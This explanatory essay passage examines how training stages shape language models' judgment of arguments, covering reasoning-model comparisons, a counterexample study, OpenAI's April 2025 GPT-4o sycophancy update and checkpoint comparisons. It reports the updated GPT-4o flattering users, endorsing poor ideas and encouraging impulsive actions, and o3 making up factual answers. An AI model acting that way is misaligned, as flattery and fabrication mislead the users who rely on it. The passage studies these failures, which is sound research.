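Neither study settles whether skill transfers from mathematics and code. A model with its thinking switched off has still been trained to think, and that training may have improved its direct answers too. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which has no extended thinking, and o3, a reasoning model, have version dates two days apart in April 2025. o3's error was 0.033 lower. Between the smaller models, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, the gap was 0.024. These pairs weren't among the ten, and the models may differ in much besides their reasoning training, but both gaps are larger than any in the direct comparison.

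The Mistral pairs are closer to a before-and-after test, because the French company Mistral built its Magistral reasoning models from its ordinary ones. Both reasoning models scored slightly higher than the models they were built from, but by less than the margin of error on either score. If reasoning training had made them much better or much worse at judging arguments, the difference should have been visible.

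Together with the rising scores, these results suggest that most of the progress is in what models can do without written reasoning. Opus 4.8 had a lower error without written reasoning (0.065) than GPT-5 had with it in 2025 (0.080), although the two tests used different samples of critiques. Larger base models, better training text and improvements to every kind of training could all have contributed.

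### Writing objections as well as judging them

The index measures only how well models judge arguments. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models produce them. A model received a simple definition, such as "a game is an activity done for fun", and looked for a case that the definition gets wrong. Another copy of the model then repaired the definition, and the cycle repeated. The study covered 20 concepts, including friend, neighbour and lying.

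Five people, the two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy, judged 60 of the counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 produced. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the same cases. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a person and the model, the model accepted the counterexample and the person rejected it.

One good counterexample was a professional poker player who is stressed and not enjoying himself but is still playing a game. A more doubtful one was children's make-believe without fixed rules, which four of the five people said is not a game. Opus accepted this counterexample, partly on the grounds that developmental psychologists and game theorists call such play a game. The people gave short verdicts and admitted being unsure more often than Opus did.

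Opus could tell better counterexamples from worse ones to some extent, and its verdicts agreed with each person's about as well as people's verdicts agreed with one another's. Its main fault was accepting counterexamples too readily, perhaps partly because it was grading the work of another copy of itself. A correlation measure like the one in the index would largely miss this fault, but a model that accepts bad objections will revise good definitions unnecessarily.

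In longer runs with a mixture of three other models, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds, while their accuracy, as Opus judged it, stopped improving after the second round. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48% to 9%. Part of that fall is expected, because a better definition has fewer flaws to find. But the models kept producing objections, and the repairs turned the definitions into lists of special cases. These results don't show which stage of training caused this behavior.

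### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has said which feedback it thought had changed the behaviour of one of its models. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users found that the updated model praised them excessively and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

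The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and trained it on newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

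A simple calculation shows how a modest change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a frank one, and the users' signal scores it 0.5 above. If the users' signal has a weight *w* and the primary reward has the rest, the combined advantage of flattery is

$$0.5\,w - 0.3\,(1-w) = 0.8\,w - 0.3$$

OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, so the numbers here are invented. Flattery increases the reward once the weight *w* exceeds 37.5%. Under the standard objective with β = 0.1, raising *w* from 30% to 45% more than triples the odds of a flattering answer.

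A user's click is a different kind of judgment from a paid rater's. The user is judging an answer to their own question, often about their own plan or belief. They usually see only one answer, without instructions on what to look for. Most users never click, so the ratings come from those who felt strongly enough to respond. A paid rater typically has written instructions and two answers side by side, and has no stake in the user's plan. The difference is one of degree, because Sharma and colleagues found that paid raters also lean towards answers that match the user's beliefs. The episode also doesn't compare the two groups directly, because several things changed at once and the primary signal included more than paid raters' judgments.

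Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it. A few people looking closely had noticed a problem that had not shown up in a larger number of ordinary ratings. This is only one case, and testers may have had similar misgivings about updates that turned out fine.

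### Comparing checkpoints from one training run

The cleanest way to find out what each kind of training does would be to compare copies of a model from before and after it, rather than study only finished models. The essay *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* proposes that companies save these copies, called checkpoints, before and after each major kind of training and compare them on philosophical work. An earlier checkpoint might do better than the finished model.

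The essay suggests that RLVR is more likely than human feedback to cause problems, and predicts three effects. RLVR could narrow the range of ideas a model produces. It could teach the model to stop admitting uncertainty, so that it guesses at questions that have answers and treats open questions as settled. It could also make the model's writing worse in ways that are hard to notice, with compressed jargon that seems precise but isn't.

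Evidence that RLVR narrows a model's outputs comes mostly from mathematics and code, where some studies found that base models solve more problems than RLVR-trained ones when both get many attempts. Other groups dispute this. Preference training also narrows outputs, so RLVR can't be the only cause. Some narrowing is desirable, since a model that stops producing bad answers has a smaller range of outputs.

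On the second effect, the essay points out that o3 made up answers to factual questions about people 33% of the time, twice as often as o1. But o3 was much less overconfident than o1 on the very hard questions in Scale's test, so which model looks better depends on the questions. Nobody seems to have measured whether models increasingly treat open questions as settled. The essay suggests trying questions such as "why did Gödel prove that arithmetic is inconsistent?", which has a false premise, and "which moral theory is correct?"

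RLVR might just as well help. The essay acknowledges that conceptual research also requires a model to keep a long argument coherent and check its steps, and that training on mathematics and code develops those abilities. The variety that seems lost may only be suppressed, and asking for several different answers may bring some of it back. An earlier checkpoint might then be better at producing ideas and a later one better at criticizing them.

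A fair comparison of checkpoints would have to account for the number of attempts. Suppose an early checkpoint has a 10% chance of finding the best objection to any argument on each attempt, which gives it an 81% chance of finding it at least once in 16 attempts. Suppose a later checkpoint always finds the best objection to 60% of arguments and never finds it for the rest. The later checkpoint is far better for someone who asks once, but worse for a researcher who collects 16 answers and has a good way to choose among them.

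Comparing checkpoints from just before and just after the RLHF stage would hold fixed most of what differs between released models, including the base model and its earlier training. If experts who didn't know which checkpoint wrote which arguments preferred those from the later one, something in that stage would be responsible. But developers often mix training stages, and a model that has had no reinforcement learning may still have learned to imitate the reasoning of one that has.

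The rating itself would be feasible. If experts truly preferred one checkpoint's critiques 60% of the time, a comparison of about 200 pairs would have roughly an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant preference. Rating those 400 short critiques would take between 33 and 100 hours at LMCA's usual pace. Only the companies have the checkpoints of their largest models, but researchers could start with open models that come in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions.
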